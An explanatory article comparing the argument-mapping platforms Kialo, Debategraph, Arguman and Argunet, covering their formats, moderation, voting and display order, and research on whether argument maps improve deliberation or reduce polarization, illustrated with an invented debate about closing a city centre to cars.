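# Online argument-mapping platforms: Kialo, Debategraph, Arguman and Argunet

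## What are these platforms, and how does each represent a debate?

An argument map is a diagram that shows claims and which of them support or oppose which others. An online argument-mapping platform lets many people build a map together. Each user adds a short statement and attaches it to the statement it bears on, and others can then support or attack it. The thesis is at the top, and every other claim bears on it directly or indirectly. Kialo, Debategraph, Arguman and Argunet are four of many such platforms. Jeuris (2018), in *Socratrees*, cites a review of 37 public systems for arguing on the web and notes that such systems remain a niche outside research.

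All four platforms respond to the same problem with comment threads, which list posts in the order they arrived, regardless of which post answers which. Someone who joins on the third day may repeat an objection that was raised on the first day and answered on the second, because the answer is now buried under two hundred other posts. Chaudoin, Shapiro and Tingley (2017), in *Revolutionizing Teaching and Research with a Structured Debate Platform*, trace the shallowness of much online discussion to this linear format. They add that splitting a discussion into separate threads often fails to bring together arguments that belong to the same line of reasoning. LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning, keeps a wish list for debate tools, where its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, asks for one that keeps people from going round in circles.

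An argument map puts each point in one place. A reply appears under the claim it answers, whenever it was posted, so readers can look under an objection to see whether anyone has answered it.

An invented debate will show how the four platforms differ. A city council is considering a ban on cars, and four residents speak in turn:

- The city should close its centre to private cars.
- Shops would lose customers.
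- Shops in cities that did this kept their trade.
- Those cities had better public transport.

The opening sentence is the thesis. Each of the others objects to the one before it.

### Kialo

Kialo has the simplest format of the four, a pro/con tree. Every claim sits under one parent and counts either for it or against it. Kialo Edu, the version of the site for schools, puts pros in green on the left and cons in red on the right, and asks that claims run to two sentences at most. The car debate becomes a single branch:

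- Thesis: The city should close its centre to private cars.
  - Con: Shops would lose customers.
    - Con: Shops in cities that did this kept their trade.
      - Con: Those cities had better public transport.

Each con on Kialo opposes the claim directly above it, so a chain of three cons can contain points on both sides of the thesis. In this example, the claim about other cities attacks an objection, so it supports closing the centre, and the claim about public transport weakens that support. A reader has to keep track of which side each con helps. Kialo also puts two different kinds of reply in the same red column. Someone could deny the claim about other cities by citing figures that show their shops did lose trade. The resident who brings up public transport accepts that those shops kept their trade but doubts that the same would happen in this city.

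The tree needs upkeep because people do not always check the existing claims before adding their own. Kialo Edu's *Avoiding Duplicate Claims* explains that the software displays the existing claims whose text most resembles the one a user is writing, and that if a point belongs in two places, a user can link a single claim to both. Users can also mark a claim as unrelated to its parent or as containing two points, and moderators can then move or edit it. Jeuris found that hardly anybody links claims to a second place. He points out that a claim can be reused only if it makes sense away from its original place. "Those cities had better public transport" does not, because a reader who saw it elsewhere would not know which cities it meant.

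Chaudoin and colleagues, writing in the month of the public launch, also describe a form with several theses, each with its own pros and cons. This form suits a choice among several options, so the council could use it to compare the ban with a congestion charge and a bigger car park. One of the three had already tried the ordinary form in a doctoral seminar in autumn 2016. In a week, fifteen students in two teams wrote 122 claims, with sources, on whether development aid harms international security. The students reportedly found it far richer than a normal seminar. But Chaudoin and colleagues did not compare the exercise with any other method, and they thank Kialo's team for comments, so their paper is more useful as a description of the tool than as evidence for it.

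Errikos Pitsos, a German-born entrepreneur, founded Kialo (Esperanto for "reason") in 2011 and opened the public site in August 2017. For some time it was unclear how the company would fund itself. In 2018 Pitsos talked of selling the software to companies for internal decisions, and *Can Kialo turn online shouting into enlightened debate?* (2018), a Harvard Business School student essay from that November, listed the business model among the things management still had to settle. In an entry in Google's catalogue of add-on software, updated in June 2025, Kialo describes itself as a nonprofit funded entirely by a private foundation. In an exhibitor's entry from the same year, it adds that the foundation is German. Neither entry names the foundation.

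In 2019 the company launched Kialo Edu, which uses the same format as the public site but keeps every discussion private. Teachers need an account, but students can join through a link. Teachers can hide names, set tasks and grade contributions. The company recommends Kialo Edu for ages eight and up and, for privacy reasons, advises teachers against using the public site with students.

Both sites were running in 2026. In July 2023, Kialo said its public site had more than 18,000 debates and 720,000 claims, or about 40 claims per debate. For the company's whole operation, Kialo Edu reports 5 million arguments and 200,000 classroom discussions, in 48 languages, but it does not break down the 5 million. Unless the public site has more than tripled in size since 2023, most of those arguments are in classroom discussions that outside readers cannot see.

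### Arguman

On Arguman, a user posts a contention, and others attach premises that begin with "because", "but" or "however". The project's documentation, *Argüman.org*, lists the three conjunctions without defining them. *Argüman*, an entry in ParticipateDB's directory of public participation tools, describes "because" as a reason in support, "but" as an objection and "however" as an additional condition.

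In this form the car debate sounds almost like speech: the city should close its centre to private cars, *but* shops would lose customers, *but* shops in cities that did this kept their trade, *however* those cities had better public transport. With "however", the fourth resident can accept the evidence from other cities and attach a condition to it, which Kialo's red column has no way to record. But readers can't tell from "however" which side the condition helps, and one user may choose "however" where another would choose "but". That is awkward on a site that turned users' votes into ratings of support and objection.

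Arguman also showed each debate as one large tree. WordDisk's *Argüman*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, repeats a complaint that the trees grow very dense and that the interface does little to show which arguments deserve attention. This would only be a problem in large debates, such as one with four hundred claims.

Developers, most of them in Turkey, began Arguman in 2014 as open-source software, and the site came to offer argument mapping in English, Turkish, French and traditional Chinese. It was offline by 2023. The code, which has 39 contributors, is still on GitHub under a free licence, so anyone with a server can set up a new copy of the site, though it would start without any debates.

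### Debategraph

A debate on Debategraph starts with a question. Peter Baldwin, a former Australian minister for higher education, and David Price, who has a Cambridge doctorate in philosophy, launched the site in March 2008, one from Sydney and the other from Somerset. According to Holotopia's admiring profile, *David Price*, Baldwin left politics early and learned to program after watching politicians vote on issues they did not understand. The profile places the site in the tradition of the "issue-based information system", a method that Horst Rittel and his collaborators at Berkeley began developing in the 1960s and 70s for problems so complex that people cannot even agree on what the problem is.

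A map in that tradition has several kinds of entry. ParticipateDB's *Debategraph* lists issues, positions, arguments and evidence. These are connected by typed links, each labelled with its kind, such as "answers the question", "supports" or "opposes". The car thesis would therefore sit below a question, such as "How should the city deal with traffic in its centre?", and closing the centre would be one of several positions, alongside a toll or a ring road. "Shops would lose customers" would oppose the closure, with the two replies underneath, much as on Kialo.

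The real difference lies in the sideways connections. Debategraph lets users relate entries in different parts of a map, so someone could tie the claim about public transport to a second question, "Should the city improve its buses first?" What came in as an objection is now also the beginning of a proposal. SpicyNodes' *Debategraph Visualizes Discourse*, a post on the blog of another mapping tool, followed a real trail of this kind. A search for the BP oil spill led to the question of what President Obama should do next, and that question opened on to an energy plan and a further question about how to cut oil consumption. (The search also turned up blood pressure.)

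Such a web soon becomes too large to take in at once. Jeuris notes that Debategraph deals with this by showing only the selected entry and those around it. LessWrong's entry on the site includes a warning not to zoom out too far.

In *The great debates*, a column from Debategraph's first months, Weinberger (2008) found the site promising because readers can expand its short entries and users can add evaluations. His doubt was about debates in general. He recalled a lunch guest who thought Boston's taxi drivers were stupid for objecting to compulsory toll transponders, and whose wife took the drivers' side. Everything the couple said would have fitted into Debategraph, but Weinberger thought they were arguing about whether the world is basically fair, and that no argument about tollbooths would move either of them. The doubt applies to all four platforms, since a map can hold only the reasons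 people are prepared to write down, and a resident who defends the shops may care mostly about her own parking space.

Debategraph drew government and media attention in its first three years. In February 2009, *The Independent* published a piece by Price on mapping the Middle East conflict. The White House used the site in its open-government consultation that year, and in 2010 the British Foreign Office used it for a map on nuclear policy and CNN used it for Christiane Amanpour's programme. A teaching guide from the University of Oklahoma, K20 Center's *DebateGraph*, explains how to start a new map and credits the site to a body called Thoughtgraph. The guide suggests that classrooms used the site for longer. It is uncertain whether the site is still in active use in 2026.

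### Argunet

Argunet asks the most of its users. A group in the philosophy department of the Freie Universität Berlin built it as a desktop program, with a shared server for people who want to work on a map together. According to SpicyNodes' *Seriously Mapping Arguments* (2010), which draws on the program's own FAQ, its maps are logical reconstructions of a controversy and leave little room for free drawing. An argument in this sense has premises and a conclusion, and the mapper writes out each of them. "Shops would lose customers" is hardly an argument at all until somebody supplies what it takes for granted:

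1. The shops in the centre depend on customers who drive.
2. If the city closes the centre to private cars, many of those customers will stay away.
3. So the shops would lose customers. (From 1 and 2.)
4. The city should not do anything that costs its shops customers.
5. So the city should not close its centre to private cars. (From 3 and 4.)

The resident stated only the third line, but most of what people could usefully dispute is in the others. The first is a factual claim that the city could check by asking shoppers how they travelled. The fourth is too strong, because few people would give shopkeepers a veto over every policy. A careful mapper would have to weaken it and then check whether the conclusion still follows.

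The claim about other cities also depends on an unstated premise, which is that this city resembles those cities in whatever kept their shops in business. If it does, shops here would keep their trade, which contradicts the third line. With the premise stated, it is clear that the reply about public transport attacks the resemblance and not the other cities' record.

SpicyNodes explains that relations of attack and support only connect the plausibility of one sentence to that of another. These links don't settle who is right. A reader learns that she cannot believe both that the shops would lose customers and that they would keep their trade, but she has to decide for herself which belief to give up.

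Argunet's latest version is still 2.0, from April 2013. The download page of Argunet (2013) still offers it and shows zero downloads for the week. According to a commenter in the forum thread *Argdown*, the makers have moved on to a notation of the same name. The user types premises and conclusions as plain text, and the software draws the map. Argdown reached version 2.0 in December 2025, and the DebateLab at KIT, a university in Karlsruhe, funds its development. The worked example on its home page, by Gregor Betz, treats a debate about censorship the same way the list above treats the shops. It breaks the remark that everyone must be free to express herself into three premises, one of which is that freedom of speech is an absolute right. An opposing argument attacks only that premise.

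### Ease of use and logical precision

The car debate took four sentences in Kialo, but in Argunet the first objection alone takes five, and the two replies take about five more. Jeuris describes the same trade-off in terms of layout, saying that grouping pros and cons under a claim, as Kialo does, gives a clearer and more concise overview than a graph but allows fewer kinds of connection.

Jeuris also has some evidence about how much structure people will tolerate, though it comes from his own site, Socratrees, rather than any of the four platforms. Socratrees offered only statements that support or oppose one another. Over six weeks, 18 users posted 128 statements. Jeuris reports that contributing was a complex task even in this simple format, although most users learned to do it well with little guidance. A trial with so few people, all volunteers, is weak evidence about the general public.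 Still, the result makes it hard to imagine casual visitors writing out premises as in Argunet. According to LessWrong's list, one member could not work out how to move the boxes in Argunet. On the same list, Yudkowsky asks for elaborate argument types to be left out because, he says, nobody uses them.

It may be possible to keep the logic while sparing people the labour. *Dialog-Based Online Argumentation*, a position paper by Krauthoff, Baurmann, Betz and colleagues, proposes that participants respond to one argument at a time, as if talking with someone who had spoken earlier, and never see the whole structure. The paper makes the ambitious claim that this needs no training and still supports the full complexity of real arguments.

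A Kialo user can add "Most of the shops' customers come by car" as a pro under the claim about lost customers. The format does not require this premise, and a debate can run to hundreds of claims without it. Kialo has the simplest format and by far the largest following, but its popularity may reflect its resources rather than a public preference for simplicity. It has a foundation behind it and a staff of more than 60, while Arguman had volunteers and Argunet had a group in a philosophy department.

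## What decides which arguments get in, and which ones readers see?

A fifth resident now joins the debate about cars in the city centre. On Kialo, her contribution must fit the pro/con format, and a moderator may have to approve it. Other users' votes then affect how high it appears on the page, and a hurried reader may stop before reaching it. Nearly all the research on these steps concerns Kialo, partly because every reply there already has a pro or con label that researchers can count.

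### The pro/con format

The resident might want to ask whether the centre means the old town or everything inside the ring road. The others may be arguing about two different bans, in which case her question would help them more than another argument would. But it doesn't argue for or against anything. Kialo Edu's *Marking a Claim for Review* lists eight marks that moderators can put on a faulty entry, including "Not a claim" for anything that does not argue for or against the claim above it.

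A LessWrong commenter used cases like this to argue that sorting everything into pros and cons helps when a question really is a matter of weighing two sides, but that hardly any question worth discussing is. In the commenter's view, the best contributions clarify the question, propose something neither side had considered, or make the question moot. The commenter concluded that argument-mapping sites aren't worth reading because they have no place for such contributions and so do not attract them.

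Kialo's team replied that a debate can have several theses and that users can comment on claims. Having several theses solves part of the problem, because the resident could propose a congestion charge as an alternative to the ban. But according to Kialo Edu's *Participant Roles and Permissions*, only an admin can switch a debate from one thesis to several, so she would have to persuade an admin first.

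Her question about the centre could go in a comment. Another LessWrong user complained that comments on Kialo are easy to miss, often fill up with talk about how to run the debate and have no effect on the ratings. If an admin notices the question, they will probably make the thesis more exact, such as "The city should close everything inside the ring road to private cars." That would be an improvement, but the claims people wrote with the old town in mind would still be underneath it.

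Debategraph's typed links are more flexible, because a map there starts from a question and users can add new positions and further questions. But neither site handles news that makes a debate moot very well. If the regional government had already decided to replace cars with trams on the main streets, for example, that fact would appear on Kialo as one con among many, unless an admin put it in the background text.

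The commenter seems right about what the format leaves out, but too harsh about what remains. Councils do vote yes or no on bans, and a list of considerations on each side helps them. It is hard to know how much good material the format excludes, because people who see no place for a point mostly don't post it.

### Moderators

Suppose the resident has a claim that does fit, and wants to add it as a con under "Those cities had better public transport": "This city's buses now run just as often." What she can do with it depends on her role in the debate. Kialo Edu describes six roles, each with all the powers of the one below it. A viewer can open the debate. A suggester can propose claims and, if voting is on, vote. A writer can publish claims directly and edit or delete them later, and an editor can do the same to anybody's claims. An admin can also accept suggestions, invite people and change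 their roles. The highest role is owner, which by default belongs to the person who created the debate, and an admin cannot demote the owner.

Newcomers to a public Kialo debate start as suggesters, so their claims go into a queue. According to Kialo Edu's *Suggesting Claims*, only the suggester, the owner and the admins can see a claim there. While waiting, the suggester can edit it, move it or attach further suggestions to it. An admin can publish the claim by accepting it, or reply with a comment, perhaps to ask for a source. Kialo Edu's advice to admins also mentions hiding a suggestion, which takes it off the pending list, so other readers never learn that someone made the point.

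In *Managing conflict in online debate communities*, Beck, Neupane and Carroll (2019) drew on ten months as participants and observers on Kialo. They found that moderators take positions on the topics they moderate, and that clashes between their beliefs and values are a common source of conflict. Some of that conflict is to be expected on a debate site, but the harmful kind distracts moderators from looking after the debate and can drive people off the site.

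Beck and colleagues suggest that the interface show each moderator's position on the thesis. Kialo would already have much of the information for this, because users can vote on a thesis. The resident would then know that the admin who turned down her claim opposes the closure, but she might take this as proof of bias even if the claim was only a duplicate. Beck and colleagues' observation cannot establish how often a moderator's opinion changes a decision.

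Kialo's team wrote on LessWrong that it had not seen much bias from letting a debate's creators choose who may write, because one-sided debates look foolish. That may discourage creators from leaving out every con, but a debate with twenty claims on each side could still look balanced while missing the best con.

Moderators elsewhere also treat contributors unequally, and some defend it. Heitmayer (2026) analysed interviews with 32 Reddit moderators who together oversaw 123 forums. Their idea of a good discussion largely matched the standard theory of deliberation on civility and rationality, but not on equality. They put more weight on keeping out people who act in bad faith, meaning those who repeatedly break the rules and refuse to make amends. Other rule-breakers get a chance to put things right after a warning or a temporary ban.

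Kialo's marks work in a similar way, since whoever wrote a marked claim is notified and can fix the fault. But Reddit's moderators, as Heitmayer describes them, exclude people for how they have already behaved, whereas Kialo makes every newcomer to a public debate wait for approval. This probably keeps out most trolls, but it also makes honest newcomers depend on the goodwill of people who may disagree with them.

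A fair moderator still has to judge evidence, and the format gives little help with that. In *What Can Philosophy Do For Humanity?*, the philosopher Robert Hanna extracts eight worries from a blog post by Josh Steichmann, an early critic of Kialo. One, as Hanna puts it, is that nothing in the technology separates adequate evidence from misleading evidence or lies. Steichmann complained of users who support the idea that gender is biological by linking to a definition of epigenetics. Hanna accepts the point but replies that telling good evidence from bad is a problem for the whole theory of knowledge, not for Kialo in particular.

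The reply is correct, but it does not help someone decide whether to trust a debate on the site. Kialo has an "Unsupported" mark for claims without evidence, but a claim can avoid it by having a suitable source or supporting pros, and those pros may have no sources themselves. If the claim "Shops in cities that did this kept their trade" links to a report, somebody still has to read it and find out who paid for it.

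### Impact votes

Once a claim has been added, users can rate its impact from 0 to 4. Kialo Edu's *About Voting* tells them to consider how true or persuasive the claim is and how relevant it is to the claim directly above, which it sums up as "Impact = Veracity + Relevance". Taken literally, the formula would give half marks to a true but irrelevant claim. The same page treats such claims as having little impact, which would fit multiplication better. Either way, readers cannot tell from a low score whether voters found a claim false or irrelevant.

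Kialo averages the votes on each claim and puts the claims with the highest averages first. If one person rates a claim 0, four rate it 3 and three rate it 4, the average is 3. A separate gauge shows how many people have voted, but it is full at ten votes, so a claim with ten votes looks as well tested as one with four hundred. Voters on the public site were fairly generous up to 2019, giving a 3 or a 4 in nearly half of the votes in a large sample.

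In December 2020, a member of a committee on the programming language Haskell objected that, without votes, a Kialo map would show three cons and no pros if eight members liked a proposal and three disliked it for different reasons. Breitner (2020) replied on the committee's mailing list that Kialo was for mapping arguments, not for voting. He then switched on impact votes to make the most relevant claims more prominent, while the committee went on deciding by email ballot. Impact votes only partly answer the objection, because they can move three weak cons down the page but don't show the eight members' support unless one of them writes a pro or they vote on the thesis.

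Users can rate a claim without reading the replies to it. Kialo Edu's *Guided Voting* describes a mode that guides users through rating everything in the top three levels of a debate before they reach levels four to six, so they often rate a claim before seeing the objections to it.

A vote also counts only for the claim it is on. Suppose "Shops would lose customers" has an average of 3.5 when someone adds a con beneath it, saying that shops in other cities kept their trade. Even if every voter gives the new claim a 4, the old one keeps its 3.5 and its place at the top of the thesis's cons. Someone reading the thesis's pros and cons sees a strong objection and can't tell, without opening it, that it has been answered. Guided Voting asks users to review their votes when they have rated both a con and the claim above it highly, but this doesn't affect the votes of people who left before the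 con was added.

A LessWrong user approved of keeping the scores separate, because scores passed up the tree would depend too much on who had voted. If drivers outnumbered cyclists among the voters, their ratings of small points at the bottom would add up to a verdict on the ban.

Voters may also copy one another. In the classroom version, everyone can see everyone's votes unless an admin changes the setting, although Guided Voting hides them. Young and colleagues report in *Ranking comment sorting policies in online debates* that users of the public site could not see a claim's existing votes while casting their own.

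### Display order

Most readers will not finish a large debate, so the order of the claims matters. *GraphNLI* (Agarwal, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes a copy of 1,560 Kialo debates from January 2020. The median debate had 68 claims, so someone who reads five has seen about 7% of it. A few very large debates raised the mean to 204. Kialo's own figures for 2023 give an average of about 40 claims per debate, so the copy probably over-represents busier debates. In most of the copied debates, 40% to 60% of the replies were pros.

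Young and colleagues wanted to know which order gives such a reader the best idea of the whole debate. They treated each debate as a bipolar argumentation framework, which is a set of claims joined by two kinds of link, attack and support. On Kialo, each con attacks the claim above it and each pro supports it. Under the theory, a claim wins if nothing attacks it or if all its attackers lose, and it loses if any winning claim attacks it.

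The debate about cars, before the fifth resident's claim about buses, is a simple case:

- Thesis: The city should close its centre to private cars.
- A, against the thesis: Shops would lose customers.
- B, against A: Shops in cities that did this kept their trade.
- C, against B: Those cities had better public transport.

Nobody has answered C, so it defeats B. With B defeated, nothing counters A, so A defeats the thesis. But a reader who stops at B sees a good answer to A and no objection to that answer, and concludes that the thesis stands.

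Young and colleagues measured how far reading only part of a debate misleads readers by comparing the claims that appear to win in the part read so far with those that win in the full debate. They used the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of claims in both groups divided by the number in at least one. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

| Read so far | Appear to win | Win in the full debate | Overlap |
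|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis | Thesis | A, C | 0 |
| Thesis, A | A | A, C | 0.5 |
| Thesis, A, B | Thesis, B | A, C | 0 |
| Thesis, A, B, C | A, C | A, C | 1 |

Reading one more claim can make the reader less accurate, as it does here, where the reader is half right after A and completely wrong after B. The score for a reading order is the average overlap across all the points where a reader might stop, including before the first claim. In this example the score is 0.3. In a debate with no attacks, it is always 0.5.

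Reading order matters once a debate has branches. Suppose someone adds the pro "The air would be cleaner" to the thesis, nobody answers it, and voters rate it above A. Reading the oldest replies first, one branch at a time, scores 0.33, while starting with the popular claim about air scores 0.35.

Young and colleagues did this for 4,365 trees of claims from Kialo, collected up to March 2019. They tried two ways of turning impact votes into a measure of how much users liked a claim, and found no significant difference between them. These are the median scores:

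| Reading order | All stopping points | After five claims |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest first, jumping between threads | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Oldest first, one thread at a time | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Most liked first, one thread at a time | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Showing the most-liked claims first therefore showed readers more of the winning claims than showing the earliest first, by a small but statistically significant margin. Staying in one thread until it ended made more than twice as much difference as sorting by popularity. The test may understate the gain from popularity because it put the older claim first whenever two had equal scores, so claims without votes appeared in the same order either way.

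Many of the trees were also pieces of Kialo debates rather than whole ones. The program collected 1,056 debates, but the researchers cut every link in which a reply was older than the claim it answered, as can happen when an editor moves a claim. They also deleted claims with no text. This left 49,040 separate trees, most of them tiny, and the researchers kept those with at least ten claims, which had 29 on average. The study used no human readers, only a simulated one that follows one thread to the bottom before starting another. Kialo also lets people look across all the replies to a claim, but the researchers left that reading order for later work.

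### What it means to win

In these studies, whether a claim "wins" depends only on the links between claims, not on what they say or whether they are true. If a moderator accepts the fifth resident's claim that the buses now run just as often, C falls, B recovers, A falls and the thesis wins. The thesis would win even if her claim were false, as long as nobody answered it. If the moderator hides her claim, the thesis loses.

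This version of the theory also treats pros severely, because a successful attack on a pro defeats the claim it supports. Someone who shows that the air would not be cleaner defeats the ban, even if it has nineteen other good pros. Boschi, Young and colleagues use the same rule in *Who has the last word?* (2021). They acknowledge that it treats support almost as logical necessity, but defend it as a suitably sceptical attitude to arguments online. But most pros on Kialo are separate reasons, and a person can reasonably keep her opinion after one of them is refuted.

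Together, these rules make it very hard for a much-discussed claim to win. A claim wins only if every reply to it is harmless, meaning a pro that wins or a con that loses. Let *q* be the share of replies that are pros and *p* the chance that a reply wins. The chance that any one reply is harmless is then

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*).

When half the replies are pros, as is roughly the case on Kialo, this comes to ½ whatever *p* is. If the replies are independent, a claim with *k* replies therefore wins with a probability of about (½)^*k*, which is 1/2 for one reply and 1/128 for seven. The top claims in the trees that Young and colleagues used had just over seven replies on average. By this arithmetic, a thesis with many replies nearly always loses, however good it is.

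Claims without replies win automatically, and Boschi and colleagues found that the winning claims in Kialo debates were mostly in the same places as the unanswered ones. They tried excluding unanswered claims from the count, but these still influenced which of the other claims won. A claim may have no replies because it was unanswerable, or because it was dull and many levels deep in the debate.

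This probably explains why reading one thread at a time scored so well. It takes the reader early to the end of a thread, where the unanswered claims are. Young and colleagues suspect that popular claims scored well for a better reason, which is that users like good points and good points tend to survive. They did not test this. A test would need a measure of a good point other than whether anyone had replied to it.

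## Do argument maps improve deliberation or reduce polarization?

A council that moves its car debate onto an argument map may want more residents to take part. It may want them to reason better, by giving evidence and answering objections instead of repeating themselves. It may want to reduce attitude polarization, so that drivers and cyclists end up closer together on the ban. Or it may settle for reducing affective polarization, meaning that the two camps dislike each other less even if they still disagree. Success on one of these goals doesn't guarantee success on another, since residents could write excellent arguments and still end up angrier than they were before.

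Whether people read a map or build one also matters. Residents who build a map with their opponents have to write claims, place them in the map and watch other people attack them, while those who read a finished map spend a few minutes with an argument that somebody else has organized. Most of the experiments on building used the Deliberatorium, a research platform that Mark Klein of MIT developed. Its users attach ideas to questions and arguments to ideas, much as on Debategraph.

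### The Italian Democratic Party experiment

In the spring of 2012, supporters of Italy's Democratic Party debated online how the country should reform its electoral law. *From Shouting Matches to Argument Maps*, by Klein, Spada and Paulson, describes how researchers randomly divided 640 volunteers into four groups of 160, balanced for age, education, interest in the topic and other traits. Two groups used the Deliberatorium, an argument-mapping platform, and two used a forum that ran on the same software without the map, so the pages looked alike. The debate lasted three weeks, and a vote followed.

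The map groups had stricter rules than the forum groups. Each post could contain only one idea, its author had to place it on the map, and a moderator had to approve it before other participants could see it. The moderators, ten graduate students, also corrected labels and wrote to people whose posts were unclear. In the forum groups, they only removed spam and abuse.

| | Forum | Deliberatorium |
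|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 290 | 78 |
| Logins per user | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Moderators' hours during the debate | 3 | 42 |
| Hours spent turning the debate into a map afterwards | 160 | 0 |

Participation was high in both formats. Of the 640 volunteers, 373 logged in at least once and 194 posted something, whereas a common rule of thumb is that 1% of an online community writes new posts. The team's publications differ on whether the format affected activity. *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms* (Spada, Klein and colleagues, 2014) reports that the format did not significantly change activity or retention. *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate* (Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues, 2018) reports more activity on the forum. Both could be right if people returned to the two formats about equally often but wrote more on the forum.

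Forum users also found their tool easier to use and rated the collaboration more highly. But only 95 people answered the final survey, and those who gave up in frustration may have been the least likely to answer.

Map users engaged more with each other's ideas than forum users did. They added more than twice as many arguments per idea and more often viewed and rated other people's posts. Fewer of their arguments were "self-arguments", in which people defend their own ideas. Quinto (2020), in *Reply structure and participation in online conversations enabled by argumentation platforms*, found that the forum had more redundant ideas and a few speakers at the centre of the discussion. On the map, more users linked subgroups that otherwise had little contact.

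These results fit together because people could talk easily on the forum, while the map discouraged them from repeating ideas. Suppose five residents each want to propose a congestion charge. On a forum, they write five posts, and each may get a friendly reply. On the map, the first resident posts the idea, and the other four can add arguments to it or rate it. The map then has fewer ideas, with more arguments under each, but the other four residents find the discussion less satisfying.

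Repetition is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the forum's 290 ideas and the map's 78. Someone with three half-formed proposals had to write three posts for the map, place each one and wait for approval, and some people probably didn't bother. More arguments per idea also doesn't mean more arguments in total. The forum had 3.7 times as many ideas, so the map would have needed 3.7 times as many arguments per idea to match its total. Klein, Spada and Paulson accept part of this trade-off and suggest using a forum to collect new ideas, then a map to weigh the promising ones.

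The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the map itself. The map groups also had moderators who coached them and checked every post, and a forum with 42 hours of coaching might have improved too. The moderators did most of this work in the first week, before users had learned the format. Whether the map saves work depends on what the organizers want at the end. If they want a map, it takes 42 hours instead of 163, but if a forum thread is enough, the map takes fourteen times as much work.

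The sample was narrow as well. According to Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015), the volunteers' average age was 48, two thirds were men, and 58% had gone beyond high school, compared with 33% of Italians. All of them supported the same party and knew they were taking part in research. The researchers measured activity, the structure of the debates and users' opinions of the tool. These measures don't show whether anyone's view of electoral reform became more or less extreme.

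Narrow samples are typical of the field. Shortall, Itten and colleagues (2021), in *Reason Against the Machine*, reviewed 85 publications on platforms for mass online deliberation. Argumentation tools were the most common topic, with 18 publications. The reviewers found that researchers mostly looked for technical fixes and tested them on a small and unusual part of the world's population. They also cited Klein's estimate that large debates need one human moderator for every 20 users. At that rate, a debate with 10,000 users would need 500 moderators.

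### Tone, feelings and polarization

Posts on the Italian map had about half the average toxicity score of posts on the forum. The scores came from Perspective, Google software that estimates how toxic a comment is. Moderators had approved every post on the map, which may explain part of the difference.

Klein (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested the Deliberatorium without moderators. More than 400 people used it to discuss eight *New York Times* articles, and a similar group of more than 400 discussed them on a forum. Nearly all the participants lived in Britain. The average toxicity score was 30% higher on the forum, and posts scoring above 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, were twice as common there. The gap in average scores was much smaller than in Italy, which may be because the Italian discussions had moderators, but the participants and topics also differed.

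Klein's explanation is that people in a comment thread compete for attention, and being more extreme than everyone else reliably gets it. On a map, each point stays beside competing points however forcefully its author puts it. This is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that people feel just as hostile and have less opportunity to show it. Deliberatorium users post questions, answers and arguments, and this format has no obvious place for a remark like "You only say that because you own a car." The scoring software is also crude. Klein points out that it gives a sarcastic remark about a "quote unquote expert" 4 out of 100 and a sympathetic comment about someone else's insult 76.

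Scholio, a randomized field experiment with more than 1,500 participants from around the world, gives some reason to take the simpler explanation seriously. The University of Westminster's *Scholio* describes a plan to assign readers of online news to different ways of discussing it, including the Deliberatorium and Pol.is, a platform that asks people to vote on short statements and groups them by how they voted. Half of the groups also received instructions to imagine other people's perspectives, so the researchers could test the platforms and the instructions separately and together.

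Morrell, Spada and Smith (2022), in *The Effects of Argument Visualization Platforms and Empathy Induction on Emotions*, report that neither the platforms nor the empathy instructions significantly reduced the negative feelings participants reported during the experiment. They attribute this largely to unfamiliar and frustrating software. If so, a map might calm people once they had learned to use it, but learning would frustrate them first. Negative feelings during a task are also different from dislike of the other side, since someone can be angry at the software but friendly towards opponents. The project also aimed to increase intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong, but the team's two conference abstracts don't include a result for it.

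Klein's trial and Scholio are so similar that they may share participants. If they do, they should not count as two independent tests. Klein also built the tool he tested. But if both results are right, people on the Deliberatorium wrote less toxic posts but did not feel noticeably better.

A simpler tool might avoid the frustration. In *BCause*, Anastasiou and De Liddo (2023) put 216 paid online workers into groups of 18. Some groups used an ordinary chat with "like" and "thank you" buttons. Others used one of three versions of BCause, a platform that sorts posts into positions and arguments for or against them. The workers then answered 20 questions about how engaging the discussion was and how well they had understood it. Their answers showed no significant differences, so the structure did not measurably put people off.

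Anastasiou and De Liddo also conclude that the structured versions produced less polarization. Their evidence is a network of who interacted with whom. With chat, everyone belonged to one connected network in only one of three trials, compared with all three trials of the simplest structured version. But that version required users to attach each argument to somebody's position, so the format itself probably created some of the connections. Residents who repeatedly attacked each other's claims would also count as well connected. The experiment did not measure whether anyone's opinions became more or less extreme.

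### Reading a finished map

The most encouraging result on polarization comes from a study in which participants read arguments but didn't build maps. In *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, Cullen and Sharma gave online workers in North America an argument for a wall on the US border with Mexico. Some read it as prose, and others read the same content as a map that used colour, lines and shapes to show which claims supported which. The idea was that prose overloads readers' working memory, so they simplify the argument, and their biases enter as they do so.

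Among people who read the argument as prose, opponents of the wall thought it less intelligent than supporters did. The gap disappeared among those who saw it as a map. Opponents who saw the map rated the argument 0.63 standard deviations higher than opponents who read the prose (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 1.1).

To test whether people were simply impressed by diagrams, Cullen and Sharma rearranged the claims in the map without regard to logic. The gap between opponents and supporters returned, with average ratings of 3.6 and 4.8, and the jumbled map did not differ significantly from prose on any measure. This makes the logical layout a much better explanation than the visual appeal of a diagram.

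There is less evidence on polarization. Opponents of the wall increased their support for it by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale after reading the map, compared with 0.06 after reading the prose. That is a small shift in response to a one-sided argument. Whether the two sides moved closer together also depends on the supporters, whose support might also have risen.

As for affective polarization, opponents of the wall who read the map judged the wall's supporters less morally bad than opponents who read the prose did, but only among people who scored low on a test of whether they question their first intuition. The difference was large, at 0.87 standard deviations, but the interval ran from 0.20 to 1.53. Cullen and Sharma also compared so many measures and subgroups that one or two differences will look significant by chance. They called the study a pilot and planned to repeat it with other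 arguments.

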